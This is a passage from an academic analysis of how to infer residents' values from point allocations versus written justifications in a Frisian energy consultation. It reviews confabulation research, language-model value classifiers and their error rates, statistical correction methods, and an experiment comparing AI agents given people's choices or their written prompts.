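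These experiments show that people can convincingly explain a choice they did not make, but not that they usually invent reasons for their real choices, when a true reason may be available. The evidence on that point is indirect. In the experiment with faces, explanations for real and swapped choices were similarly specific, emotional and certain, so a reader could not easily tell an invented reason from a sincere one. An analyst who has only a resident's text faces the same difficulty.

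In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Jonathan Haidt argued that confabulation is normal in moral judgement. In his account, people usually reach a verdict through a quick intuition and then reason to defend it, much as a lawyer defends a client. People do reason their way to new verdicts, but he argued that this happens mostly through discussion with others and rarely in private.

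Part of his evidence came from interviews about a story in which a brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Many people condemned the act because of its harmful consequences. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, they often still condemned it and admitted that they could not explain why. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) replied that many participants did not believe the act was harmless. After accounting for this disbelief, they found hardly anyone who condemned the act without a reason.

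Dividing points among energy plans also differs from reacting to a taboo, because people have fewer ready-made intuitions about storage capacity than about incest, and they have to compare several options. Haidt's account seems more likely to apply to the question of who should be in charge, because some residents will have had strong feelings about the market or the municipality long before they read the options.

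### Answering to please

People can also knowingly misreport or shade their values to look good. Vesely and Klöckner (2020), in *Social Desirability in Environmental Psychology Research*, looked for this in 29 papers that used questionnaires measuring a person's general tendency to present themselves favourably, for example by asking whether they have ever told a lie. People with higher scores reported only slightly greener attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with pooled correlations of 0.06 to 0.11. The correlations should have been much larger if people gave environmental answers mostly to look good.

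The average correlation is small, but the correlations vary widely between studies. Two samples in a single paper gave −0.13 and 0.29 for environmental behaviour. The method also cannot detect exaggeration that is the same for everybody, because it makes the average answer too green without correlating with anything. The result is therefore good evidence that a few respondents who flatter themselves do not distort comparisons between people, but weaker evidence that the general level of concern is real.

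Residents know that a government will act on their answers to a consultation, so they may give the reasons they think will persuade it. For example, someone who opposes turbines near their house may write about birds because the municipality can do something about birds. This is different from wanting approval, so a questionnaire on self-presentation would not detect it. Liscio and colleagues mention a related risk in their paper on value inference, that people deliberately mislead the system. They note that a single false report can matter a great deal if the government uses an egalitarian rule to combine people's rankings.

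### When giving reasons changes the choice

In the cases so far, people chose first, and the reason they gave either explained the choice or didn't. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that reasons can also influence choices.

In a 1993 experiment, students could take home either a reproduction of a famous painting or a humorous poster. Before choosing, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Of the students who gave reasons, 36% took a humorous poster, compared with 5% of those who didn't. When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

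Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams correlated with the experts' ranking at about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed their reasons.

Wilson's explanation is that people focus on whatever is easiest to put into words and then adjust their preference to fit. It is easier to write that a picture of a cat is funny than to write why a painting is moving. In Conner and Norman's review, behaviour correlated more strongly with attitudes about whether an act is pleasant (0.30) than with attitudes about whether it is useful or healthy (0.19), which fits this account. If people mostly write about usefulness, their reasons will overrepresent considerations that have less influence on what they do.

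Wilson, Kraft and Dunn found in 1989 that people who know a subject well change their minds less when they analyse their reasons. Jam experts are a questionable standard for what students should like, so the poster experiment, which asked the students themselves, is stronger evidence that analysing their reasons made their choices worse.

The residents of Súdwest-Fryslân wrote their justifications after dividing their points, so writing could have changed the points only if they went back to revise them. A consultation that asked for justifications first might get different choices. It might also find fewer conflicts between the two, because people would divide their points to match what they had just written. An analyst might take this agreement as a sign of better data when it could be an effect of the question order.

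### What each cause would look like in the data

When people sincerely hold the values they state but don't act on them, the conflicts should run mostly in one direction, whereas random mistakes would produce conflicts in both. If expense or effort holds people back, many residents will write about widely admired values and give their points to cheaper or easier options, while few will do the reverse. *Inconsistency between subjective propensity and practice* (2022), a survey of 422 consumers, supports this expectation. People were more likely to fall short of their own inclination to consume sustainably when emotional and altruistic values attracted them to it.

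People who confabulate, inventing a reason after they choose, will probably pick one that suits the option. The value-option matrix records the reasons people commonly give for each option, so invented reasons should often make the two rankings agree. A consultation with few conflicts could therefore contain a lot of confabulation, and an analyst who looks for it only among people whose two rankings are far apart will miss most of it.

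A better test, suggested by the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, is how well someone who knows only the option can guess the reason. In the annotators' counts, guessing the most common value for each option would be right for 1,172 of the 2,098 labels, or 56%. This is an upper limit on the share of reasons that are suspicious rather than an estimate of how many people invented, because sincere supporters will often have the typical reason too. But we learn little about an individual from a typical reason unless it also helps predict how they divided the rest of their points.

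| Cause | Pattern to look for | Test that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Gap caused by cost | Admired values in the text, cheaper or easier options in the points | Vary what each option would cost the participant, and see whether the conflict grows |
| Competing values | A value missing from the text explains the points | Ask for every consideration, including reasons against the option |
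| Confabulation | Typical reasons that do not predict the person's other points | Randomise the order of the options, and see whether the points change while the reasons stay the same |
| Answering to please | More admired values in the text when others can identify the writer | Make the answers anonymous for a random half of participants |
| Giving reasons changes the choice | Points move towards values that are easy to put into words | Ask a random half for their reasons before they divide their points |

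The Súdwest-Fryslân data allow only the first half of each row, the search for a pattern. Comparing the 876 residents who wrote something with the 500 who did not could not replace the last test, because residents chose whether to write and the two groups probably differed in other ways.

The example participant's one reversal worth asking about is between cooperation and self-determination. It comes from the 30 points they gave to the market and the 20 they gave to becoming a national supplier. They could have moved those points to residents doing it themselves without any personal sacrifice, so neither sacrifice nor delay is a likely explanation.

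The participant's reasons for residents doing it themselves and for a few large sites are the most common ones for those options, so they are weak evidence of whether the participant invented them. The reason for supporting the market is more distinctive because it concerns leadership, which accounts for 21% of the labels on that option, against 52% for cost. The participant may want residents to decide some things and companies to take charge of others. In that case, their reasons and points are consistent, and the conflict arises because the matrix counts the market points as support for cooperation, which this participant never mentioned.

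## When the language model misreads a justification

The example participant explained the points they gave the market option by writing, "Somebody has to take charge, and companies will." A careful reader would label this leadership (v3), but 52% of the labels on that option are cost-effectiveness (v1). A value classifier that had learned this pattern might choose v1.

### How one wrong label changes the conflict

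With the wrong label, the counts for v1 to v5 become (1, 1, 0, 0, 1), and cost moves from last place to a tie for first. The participant's choices also put cost first, so the distance between the two rankings falls from 16 to 10. Four of the six reversed pairs disappear, and a new one appears between leadership and self-determination. Other errors on the same text have smaller effects:

| Label on the market text | Justification-based ranking | Distance from choices | Reversed pairs |
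|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | v2 ∼ v3 ∼ v5 ≻ v1 ∼ v4 | 16 | 6 |
| None | v2 ∼ v5 ≻ v1 ∼ v3 ∼ v4 | 14 | 5 |
| Leadership and cost | v1 ∼ v2 ∼ v3 ∼ v5 ≻ v4 | 12 | 3 |
| Cost | v1 ∼ v2 ∼ v5 ≻ v3 ∼ v4 | 10 | 3 |

Misreading a person's justification can hide a conflict between that justification and their choices. An analyst who contacted participants in order of the distance between the two, largest first, would then reach this person much later than if the language model had read the justification correctly.

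The opposite mistake can create a conflict. Suppose a resident with the same choices writes only that companies will keep prices low. With the correct label, v1, the distance is 6 and no pairs are reversed. If the classifier chooses v3 instead, the distance rises to 12 and three pairs are reversed.

Errors about cost shift the distance in a predictable direction, because the value-option matrix always puts cost first or tied for first in the choices. When a resident's choices put cost alone in first place, wrongly adding a cost label never increases the distance, and missing one never reduces it. A classifier that overuses its most common label would make these residents look more consistent than they are.

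### Measuring a classifier's accuracy

Suppose 20 of 100 justifications are about the landscape. A classifier labels 15 justifications as being about the landscape, and 12 of those labels are right.

- Precision is the share of the classifier's labels that are right: 12/15 = 80%.
- Recall is the share of the right labels that the classifier finds: 12/20 = 60%.

The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.69

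The share of texts classified correctly would be a poor substitute. A classifier that never used the landscape label would get 80 of the 100 texts right, but its recall would be zero.

When there are several values, a micro F1 score pools their labels before calculating precision and recall, so common values count for more. A macro F1 score averages each value's F1 score, so rare values count as much as common ones.

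Liscio and colleagues report that their classifier had a micro F1 of 0.64 and a macro F1 of 0.63 on the energy consultation. Translating the texts into English and using English models raised each score by only 0.01. If precision and recall were both 0.64, about a third of the classifier's labels would be wrong, and it would miss about a third of the annotators' labels. If it missed labels independently, it would find both labels for only about 41% of the participants who had two.

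Using the classifier's labels instead of the annotators' moved residents' combined rankings by 1.88 points on average, slightly less than one reversed pair. The standard deviation was 2.88, which suggests that many rankings barely moved while some changed a lot. The average probably understates the error in a new consultation, because Liscio and colleagues trained the classifier on the same texts it then labelled.

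### Results for recent language models

Public contests drove much of the earlier work on value labelling. ValueEval'23, for which Mirzakhmedova and colleagues built their dataset, and a second contest in 2024 compared systems on shared sets of texts. Most teams trained a model on labelled examples. *EAVIT* (2025) reports that large language models can outperform earlier methods, but results from other recent tests vary widely.

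In one of the more favourable tests, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, 2026) asked 20 language models to pick the three of Schwartz's ten values that best matched each of 1,000 short Russian texts. On average, a model's first answer was right for 68.3% of the texts, and the right value was among its three answers for 89.2%. The best model's first answer was right for 85.9%. The texts were clearer than most, because the researchers kept only those on which two other models had agreed.

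In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) gave models the harder task of finding any of 19 values in single sentences from news articles and political manifestos. About half the sentences expressed none of the values. The best prompted model reached a macro F1 of only 0.241, while a far smaller model trained on labelled sentences from the same collection reached 0.314. The prompted models might have done better with worked examples, which Yeste and Rosso did not give them.

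*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) compared a language model with individual human readers on 4,503 social media posts that at least four people had rated. The model's typical error in predicting the consensus rating was 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for an individual person.

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 texts labelled with moral foundations. The models missed 19.4% of the foundations present, while human annotators missed 52.7%. But the models wrongly reported 16.1% of the absent foundations as present, compared with 10.1% for the annotators. The true labels were statistical estimates based on how reliable each annotator appeared to be.

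Even a modest rate of false labels matters when a value is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 justifications mention cooperation, about the same share as in the energy consultation. At Skorski and Landowska's average rates, a model would find 81 of them and wrongly add the label to 145 others, so most of its cooperation labels would be wrong. The average annotator would find 47 and wrongly label 91 others.

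The best models now available may make fewer mistakes than these, many of which are smaller or older. A municipality would still need to test its chosen model on its own texts and values, because the results depend heavily on both.

### How models misread texts

Writers often imply a value without naming it. For example, "Otherwise every village waits for the next one" is a reason for leadership but doesn't mention a leader. Surrounding text can make such reasons clearer, but it doesn't help every model. When Yeste and Rosso gave models the full document along with the sentence, the macro F1 of their trained models rose by about 0.03 to 0.04, but two of the three prompted models clearly got worse.

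In a consultation, the obvious context to give the model is the option that the person is justifying. "Then at least it's ours" is easier to interpret alongside the option of residents generating their own energy. But the model may then label the justification with the most common reason for that option instead of the reason in the text, as in the example participant's case. The labels would partly repeat the value-option matrix, and the analyst would find fewer conflicts.

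A model can also mistake a text's topic for a value. "The panels could stand in the fields south of the village" mentions the countryside but gives no reason to protect it. In one of Yeste and Rosso's examples, a commissioner admits that irregular migration must be handled better. A model correctly identified respect for rules, but when given background notes on the security of society, it wrongly added that value too.

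It is sometimes hard to tell whether a model is being sensitive or reading too much into a text. Skorski and Landowska describe a post about a stolen cat in which Claude found care, fairness and authority, citing authority because the writer mentions calling the police. No annotator had found any moral content, which Skorski and Landowska count as a human oversight, and an independent expert sided with the models in most cases of this kind. But a person can want the police to recover a cat without placing much value on authority.

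Closely related values cause many of the remaining errors. In the Russian test, about half of the wrong first answers were neighbours of the right value on Schwartz's circle, twice the share that chance would predict. Several of these errors ran mainly in one direction:

| Value in the text | Value chosen instead | Share of texts | Share in the opposite direction | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
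| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | Concern for everyone becomes care for people nearby |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% | Following a rule becomes the safety it brings |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | An inherited custom becomes obedience |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% | Novelty becomes pleasure |

Errors that lean in one direction do not cancel out when an analyst adds up many texts. Chetvergov and colleagues found that the models' labels overweighted openness to change, the group of values that includes self-direction and stimulation, by 4.9 percentage points and underweighted security, conformity and tradition combined by 3.0 points. The size of each error also varied by model. One model mislabeled universalism as benevolence in 80% of cases, while most such errors were fairly small in the most accurate model.

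The energy values can be similarly hard to tell apart. "The municipality should get everyone round the table" could express leadership, cooperation or both. A model that usually labelled such statements as leadership would shift the whole town's average, even if each label seemed defensible.

A model can read an objection as support, an error called reversed valence. It might label "We've had enough of the municipality taking charge" as support for leadership, although the writer rejects it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) reduces this risk by dividing the task between two models. One identifies the values in a text, and the other judges whether the text encourages, discourages or merely discusses each value. On 240 examples, the combined labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of about 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is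 complete agreement. The texts were advice written by language models, which may state their position more clearly than residents do.

Trained classifiers often lose accuracy when the topic, culture or writing style changes. To test for this, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues built a separate set of 459 arguments from a Chinese question-and-answer site, *The New York Times* and a collection of Islamic religious writings. Prompted models may be less affected. Skorski and Landowska's three models had similar average accuracy on Twitter, Reddit and news texts, between 81.5% and 83.7%.

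A new list of values still needs clear definitions. Yeste and Rosso gave their models short notes on what each value meant and how it differed from its neighbours, which raised macro F1 by 0.013 to 0.030. For the prompted model they examined further, notes chosen to suit the sentence helped, but random notes about values made little difference.

Average scores can hide poor results for people who write differently from most. A classifier that found 68% of the labels for nine-tenths of residents and only 30% for the rest would find 64% overall. A resident who mixed Frisian, the province's own language, into a Dutch text might belong to the second group. So might someone with an unusual reason, because the classifier was trained on few examples of it. Yeste and Rosso warn that errors could particularly harm people with minority or contested positions, and they discourage using value labels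 to profile individuals. This is a serious objection to treating a resident's estimated ranking as fact without checking it.

### Whether a text has a correct label

All of these scores compare a model with human labels, so they are hard to interpret when people disagree about the labels. In *Taking a SEAT* (October 2025), five annotators labeled 50 justifications from the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation. Their agreement on values was almost exactly what chance would produce, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.0144. They agreed much more on each text's topic, with a kappa of 0.51.

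The study's design probably lowered agreement. The annotators were computer science students, and only one knew the task well. They chose from 54 general values, later grouped into 20 categories, rather than from values drawn up for energy policy. The researchers also told them to follow their own perspective. With clearer texts and one value to choose for each, two annotators in the Russian study picked the same value 62% of the time (kappa 0.58). Still, a different team might have labelled the energy texts differently, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may be reasonable readings.

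*Taking a SEAT* also tested whether a model could predict how each annotator would label a text. Without information about the annotator, a small Llama model achieved an average F1 of 0.217. Adding the annotator's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic annotations for the same text and nine similar ones raised the average to about 0.35. The model scored highest for the annotator who knew the task best, at 0.444, up from 0.228. Adding only one of the four kinds gave no reliable improvement. The test was small, but it suggests that people's readings differ in partly predictable ways.

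Epstein and colleagues argue that not every case has a single correct label. That is reasonable if the label describes what a text expresses to its readers, but people running a consultation need to know what the writer meant, and the writer can often settle that by correcting the label. Until then, disagreement among readers shows how uncertain the label is.

A model can learn to report some of this uncertainty. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, found that a model better reflected the variation among readers when it learned from the full distribution of their labels. Complex wording and the polarity of a text affected both the readers' and the model's uncertainty. An analyst could use such a model to find the justifications that most need review.

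### Repairing the errors

The analyst should first have people label a random sample of justifications without seeing the classifier's answers. Choosing only difficult or surprising texts would misrepresent how often the classifier is wrong. The analyst must also keep the sample out of the classifier's training data. At least two people should label each text, so that the analyst can compare their disagreement with the classifier's errors.

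Next, the analyst should calculate precision and recall for each value, list which values the classifier confuses, and compare the results across groups of residents. A sample of 200 energy justifications would contain only about 19 that mention cooperation. If the classifier found 64% of those, the recall estimate would be uncertain by roughly 22 percentage points in either direction. The analyst can sample more heavily from rare values or small groups, as long as they know each text's probability of being chosen and account for it in the calculations.

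Additional models or readers can then identify doubtful labels. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) uses three models, treats a label as reliable only if all three agree on the value and its direction, and checks the other labels further. But models can agree on a wrong label. Chetvergov and colleagues found 62 texts on which at least half of their 20 models made the same error. Error patterns were about as similar between models from different families as between models from the same family, so choosing models from different companies may not solve this problem.

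In the example participant's case, an analyst can use a doubtful label without settling it. Whichever of the four labels in the first table the text about the market gets, the participant's choices rank cooperation above self-determination and the justifications rank them the other way round. This was the only reversal worth asking about. It does depend on the label for "We can decide this for ourselves", so that text is worth having the second reader check.

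The final repair is to correct the results statistically. Prediction-powered inference uses the hand-labelled sample to estimate the classifier's average error, then subtracts it from the classifier's result for the other texts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for a proportion:

corrected share = classifier's share − average of (classifier's label − human label) in the sample

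Suppose that a future consultation collects 20,000 justifications and the classifier labels the value "cost" as present in 20% of them. In a random sample of 200, the classifier finds cost in 44 texts (22%), while human readers find it in 34 (17%). The classifier overstates cost by 5 points in the sample, and subtracting those points from 20% gives a corrected share of 15%. On average, this correction removes the classifier's bias, because its expected error is the same in a random sample as in the other texts.

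Removing bias does not guarantee a more precise estimate. If the classifier and the readers agree on 24 of the texts that mention cost, the classifier's F1 is 0.62, close to the energy classifier's score. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, the same as an estimate from the 200 human labels alone.

A tuned version gives the classifier less weight when its labels are less informative. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) sets this weight from the relationship between the two sets of labels. Here it is 0.48, so the estimate is the human share plus 0.48 times the difference between the classifier's shares in the full collection and in the sample:

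17% + 0.48 × (20% − 22%) ≈ 16%

The standard error falls to about 2.3 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in human labels that the classifier's labels explain. In this example R² is 0.28, so about 144 human labels with the classifier would be as useful as 200 without it. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the probabilities a language model assigns to each label, not just its top choice, can affect how efficient such corrections are.

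Design-based supervised learning extends the correction to relationships, such as whether older residents mention cost more often. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains that it works even if the classifier is badly biased, provided that every text's chance of being hand-labelled is known and not too close to zero. Replacing the classifier's labels with human ones in the hand-labelled sample would leave the errors in all the other texts.

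These methods correct the results towards the human labels, including any mistakes the readers share. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem. The problem matters here because the readers in *Taking a SEAT* agreed so little that correcting towards one reader's labels could give a very different result from correcting towards another's.

Statistical correction can fix a group average but not one person's ranking. Even if we know that the classifier overstates cost by 5 points, we don't know which residents have a wrong cost label, so the example participant's distance would still be 10.

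| Repair | Effect on group averages | Effect on one person's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random hand-labelled sample | Measures the average error | Corrects labels only for texts in the sample |
| Error rates by value and group | Show which averages are unreliable | Show which labels to check first |
| Several models or readers | Reduce some errors but can leave shared ones | Identify doubtful labels and correct some of them |
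| Statistical correction | Removes average bias relative to the human labels | None |

The same approach can correct the average distance between choices and justifications. The analyst should sample people instead of separate texts, hand-label everything each person wrote, and calculate each person's distance twice, once with the classifier's labels and once with the hand labels. The average difference between the two distances is the correction. It would show whether classifier errors make conflict look more or less common than it is, but the analyst would still have to recheck the texts of anyone whose individual ranking matters.

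### Language models in place of participants

Using language models as stand-ins for residents would introduce another gap, because the models' stated values also differ from their actions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) presents ValueActionLens, a test with 14,784 actions covering 12 countries and 11 social topics. Models said whether they agreed with a value, then chose between an action that served it and one that did not. The best overall F1 score for the match between their stated values and their choices was 0.564. Rakshit and colleagues' test, VALDI, compares the values a model says it would encourage with those in the advice it gives. Reasoning before answering lowered the match for three of four models. For GPT-4o, it fell from 0.45 to 0.42 across 4,941 situations. VALDI uses a language model to label the advice, so some of the gap it measures may come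 from labeling errors.

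## Deciding whether choices or justifications deserve more trust

Some conflicts, such as the example participant's reversal between cooperation and self-determination, remain after a second reader has checked the labels. An analyst who has to report a single order needs a reason to trust one source over the other.

### The case for justifications

Siebert and colleagues take their reason from Samuel Scheffler's essay "Valuing" (2010), which separates valuing something from merely believing that it is valuable. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, summarises the account. Someone who values a thing normally:

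- believes that it is valuable;
- is prone to feel various emotions about it, depending on the circumstances;
- feels that those emotions are deserved;
- is disposed to treat considerations about it as reasons for action when deliberating.

On Scheffler's account, a person who believes that chess is valuable doesn't value it if they feel nothing about it and never consider it when planning a weekend.

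The Delft researchers rely on the last element, which they express by calling valuing "deliberatively consequential". Getting from there to a written justification takes several steps:

1. People who value privacy are disposed to treat effects on privacy as reasons when they deliberate.
2. This person deliberated before choosing.
3. They noticed that the choice affected privacy.
4. They wrote down the considerations they had weighed.

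If all four steps hold, privacy should appear in the justification. Scheffler's account supports only step 1. The other three are assumptions about how people behaved in a particular consultation.

Siebert and colleagues give the example of Alice, who values online privacy. She may seldom talk about careless sharing on social media, but she would probably mention privacy if the subject came up among friends. When she shares a photo of her conference presentation, she may put social recognition ahead of privacy. An analyst who saw only the photo could wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about privacy. But if Alice never treated privacy as a reason for doing anything, she probably wouldn't value it.

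In an interview with Richard Marshall, Scheffler calls such reasons "pro tanto", meaning they count in favour of an act but stronger reasons can outweigh them. A single choice can therefore hide a value, and so can a single justification. Asked why she shared the photo, Alice would probably mention recognition and leave out privacy, which counted against sharing. So a mention is fairly good evidence that a person values something, while one omission is weak evidence that they don't.

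Scheffler's account also leaves open how much weight a person gives each value. Two people can both treat privacy as a reason but disagree completely about what they would give up for it. The Delft researchers added the ranking of values by how often people mention them to Scheffler's account.

The account may not cover all five energy values either. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, describes it as an account of "noninstrumental" valuing, which is valuing something for its own sake. That fits the Frisian landscape better than it fits cost-effectiveness and leadership, which most people want for the sake of something else. Tenen argues that valuing a thing as a means to an end also involves adopting certain reasons, because one wants the thing to contribute to that end. If so, people who value cost-effectiveness should also mention it when they deliberate, but this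 conclusion depends on Tenen's argument as well as Scheffler's.

### When people choose without deliberating

If a resident divided the points on a first impression, step 2 fails, and we no longer have a reason to expect the text to contain the values behind the choice. The resident may be working out a reason from the choice, as people do when experimenters trick them into justifying choices they never made. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests that people may learn their own preferences this way, by observing what they did and then rationalising it.

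This doesn't make the choice more trustworthy, because points that someone divided out of habit are also poor evidence of their values.

Choices matter on Scheffler's account even when people do deliberate, because he describes valuing as partly motivational. Suppose Alice defends privacy in every discussion but gives it up in every choice, however little she gains. One such choice would be weak evidence against her sincerity, but a hundred would be a good reason to doubt that she values privacy much.

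### The case for choices

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than justifications. Their revealed-preference theory starts from the idea, as *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* puts it, that nobody can observe preferences directly but measurable choices reveal them. The usual argument is that choices have consequences, while people can endorse a value without giving anything up. A household that pays more for electricity from a local cooperative has less money for other things, but a person can praise local control, low bills and open countryside without having to choose among them.

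This argument is weaker in a consultation, where participants pay nothing at the time for supporting an expensive option. But the 100-point limit still forces some trade-offs, since a point given to storage can't also go to large wind farms. Justifications have no such limit, so participants can mention any number of values.

A more serious limitation is that the argument is about options, not values. If a resident gives 30 points to the market and none to storage, the points are good evidence that the resident prefers the market option. But inferring from them that the resident values cooperation requires the value-option matrix to be right about that person. An analyst can therefore fully accept the economists' case and still distrust the choice-based ranking of values.

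### When choices are a poor guide to what people want

Welfare economists long assumed that people's preferences were complete, consistent, independent of irrelevant features of the situation, and revealed by their choices. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, behavioural research has since found that people's choices violate the assumptions of consistency and independence in systematic ways.

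Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are preferences revealed?*, respond by distinguishing revealed preferences, which would explain what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They identify five factors that make a difference between the two more likely. Most of them could apply to the energy consultation:

| Factor | Everyday example | In the energy consultation |
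|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | Staying in an employer's default pension fund | Unlikely, because residents had to divide the points themselves |
| Complexity | Comparing insurance policies with many conditions | Likely, because each option affected several parts of the energy system |
| Limited personal experience | Buying a first house | Likely, because few residents had helped to set energy policy before |
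| Marketing by third parties | Taking a loan after seeing an advertisement | Possible, if companies or campaigners had promoted an option |
| Choices between present and future | Spending now or saving for retirement | Likely, because energy policy has effects for decades |

Beshears and colleagues also describe six approaches that together help identify normative preferences, one of which uses the preferences people report. In a passage the blog Healthcare Economist (2008) quotes, they argue that self-reports should have "some standing" in normative economics. They would also give more weight to choices people make after long experience than to first choices, which are the only kind in the Súdwest-Fryslân data.

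Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the guide to welfare but restrict what an analyst can conclude from it. They describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of available options and *d* is an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature, such as the order of the options, that may affect the choice but should not affect a planner's evaluation. Option *x* is unambiguously chosen over *y*, written *x* P* *y*, if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

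Suppose that a resident picks one plan from several sets, with the plans in two different orders:

| Plans available | Pick when the market is listed first | Pick when residents are listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Market, residents | Market | Residents |
| Market, national supplier | Market | Market |
| Residents, national supplier | Residents | Residents |
| All three | Market | Residents |

The resident unambiguously chooses both the market and the residents' plan over becoming a national supplier. The choices don't show which of those two plans the resident prefers, and Bernheim and Rangel would leave that question open. They show that ranking options by unambiguous choice never produces a cycle, and that no other criterion can settle more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice.

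They also allow an analyst to leave out some choice situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate people, if there is a good reason to. A resident's text could supply that reason. If the resident wrote "I thought the market option meant a local market for residents' own electricity", the analyst would have grounds to set that choice aside. The text would show that the resident had misunderstood the options, so it would not be overruling a valid choice.

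In *The Inversion Problem* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms which learn from people's behaviour should infer the mental states behind it instead of only predicting what people will do. A video site may correctly predict that someone will watch another clip while that person wishes they had gone to bed. To infer that wish, the site's designers need assumptions about when people act on impulse. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot supply normative assumptions of this kind.

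### An experiment that compared the two sources

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people communicate their preferences to an AI agent better through choices or through written instructions. They analyzed data from 267 American adults, after excluding six people whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, where the lotteries offered sums of money with stated probabilities. They then spent at least a minute writing a prompt that described their preferences, and could consult their earlier choices as they wrote. Later they chose from 13 similar new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents. Bonus payments could depend on the person's own choices or on either agent's, so people had a reason to choose carefully and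 write useful prompts.

The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the person's 13 earlier choices and another copy the person's prompt. Each then predicted the 13 later choices. The table also includes some comparisons:

| Information about the person | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
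| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, with a standard economic model in place of Claude | 75% |

Choices did better than people's own prompts by a statistically significant margin, but the difference was less than half a question per person. Choices did better on easy questions (99% against 95%), on hard ones (69% against 66%) and on those designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory (70% against 66%).

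Two choices from either of the more difficult groups were enough to match the written prompt, but two easy choices were not. Most people choose the same way when one lottery is clearly better, so those answers reveal little about an individual. This suggests that two well-designed trade-offs could be more informative in a consultation than many questions with obvious answers.

#### Why the prompts did worse

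Ellis and Huang attribute most of the difference to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. Claude's prompts predicted about as well as the choices did, so text can convey the necessary information. Its prompts were much longer than people's, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239. Claude also used "expected" and "value" more often than people did, and "highest" and "chance" less often.

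However, Claude's prompts summarized the choices, so their success doesn't show that people could have written equally good prompts or that people had further preferences they failed to express. The gap between the two agents was smaller for people whose own prompts resembled Claude's, but similarity explained only 1.3% of the variation in the gap.

The result depended partly on which model wrote the prompts. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it reached 71% with prompts written by GPT, no better than with people's own prompts, and 74% with prompts written by Claude.

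#### Differences between people

The agent with the choices did better for 46% of people, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The gap between the agents tended to be smaller for people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI.

The gap was larger for people whose choices departed more often from expected utility theory, in which a person weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. In one pair of questions, people chose first between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, then between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger one. The second question divides both probabilities by four, so the theory predicts that people will prefer the same prize in both. But some people take the certain prize in the first question and try for the larger one in the second.

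The researchers looked for up to four such reversals per person. Among people with none, the two agents did not differ significantly. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of the agent with the prompt by 4.1 percentage points and that of the agent with the choices by 2.6 points. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe but still influence their choices.

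#### Choosing which agent to trust

Participants also decided which of the two agents would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than chance. Most people (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was mainly inaccurate expectations. Those who trusted their prompt expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who trusted their choices were right on average but greatly overestimated the advantage.

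The 56% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that people misjudge how well their words represent them. The two agents' predictions differed on only about a quarter of the questions, or roughly three per person, so luck often decided which agent did better. The mistaken expectations are stronger evidence, because averaging over many people removes much of the luck.

The same figures give an analyst only a weak basis for favoring choices in any individual conflict. If the agents disagreed on 25% of questions and differed in accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, the agent given the choices was right in about 57% of the disagreements and the agent given the prompt in about 43%.

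#### How Claude and GPT handled conflicting information

Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both the choices and the prompt. When the two pointed to different predictions, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT 49%. The researchers link this to differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, but did not test that explanation.

An analyst who gave a language model a resident's points and texts and asked for one ranking would therefore leave the model to settle any conflicts between them. Changing the model could change the rankings even if the data stayed the same. Claude also favored the prompt even though the prompt was right in fewer than half of the disagreements.

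### What lotteries can and cannot show about values

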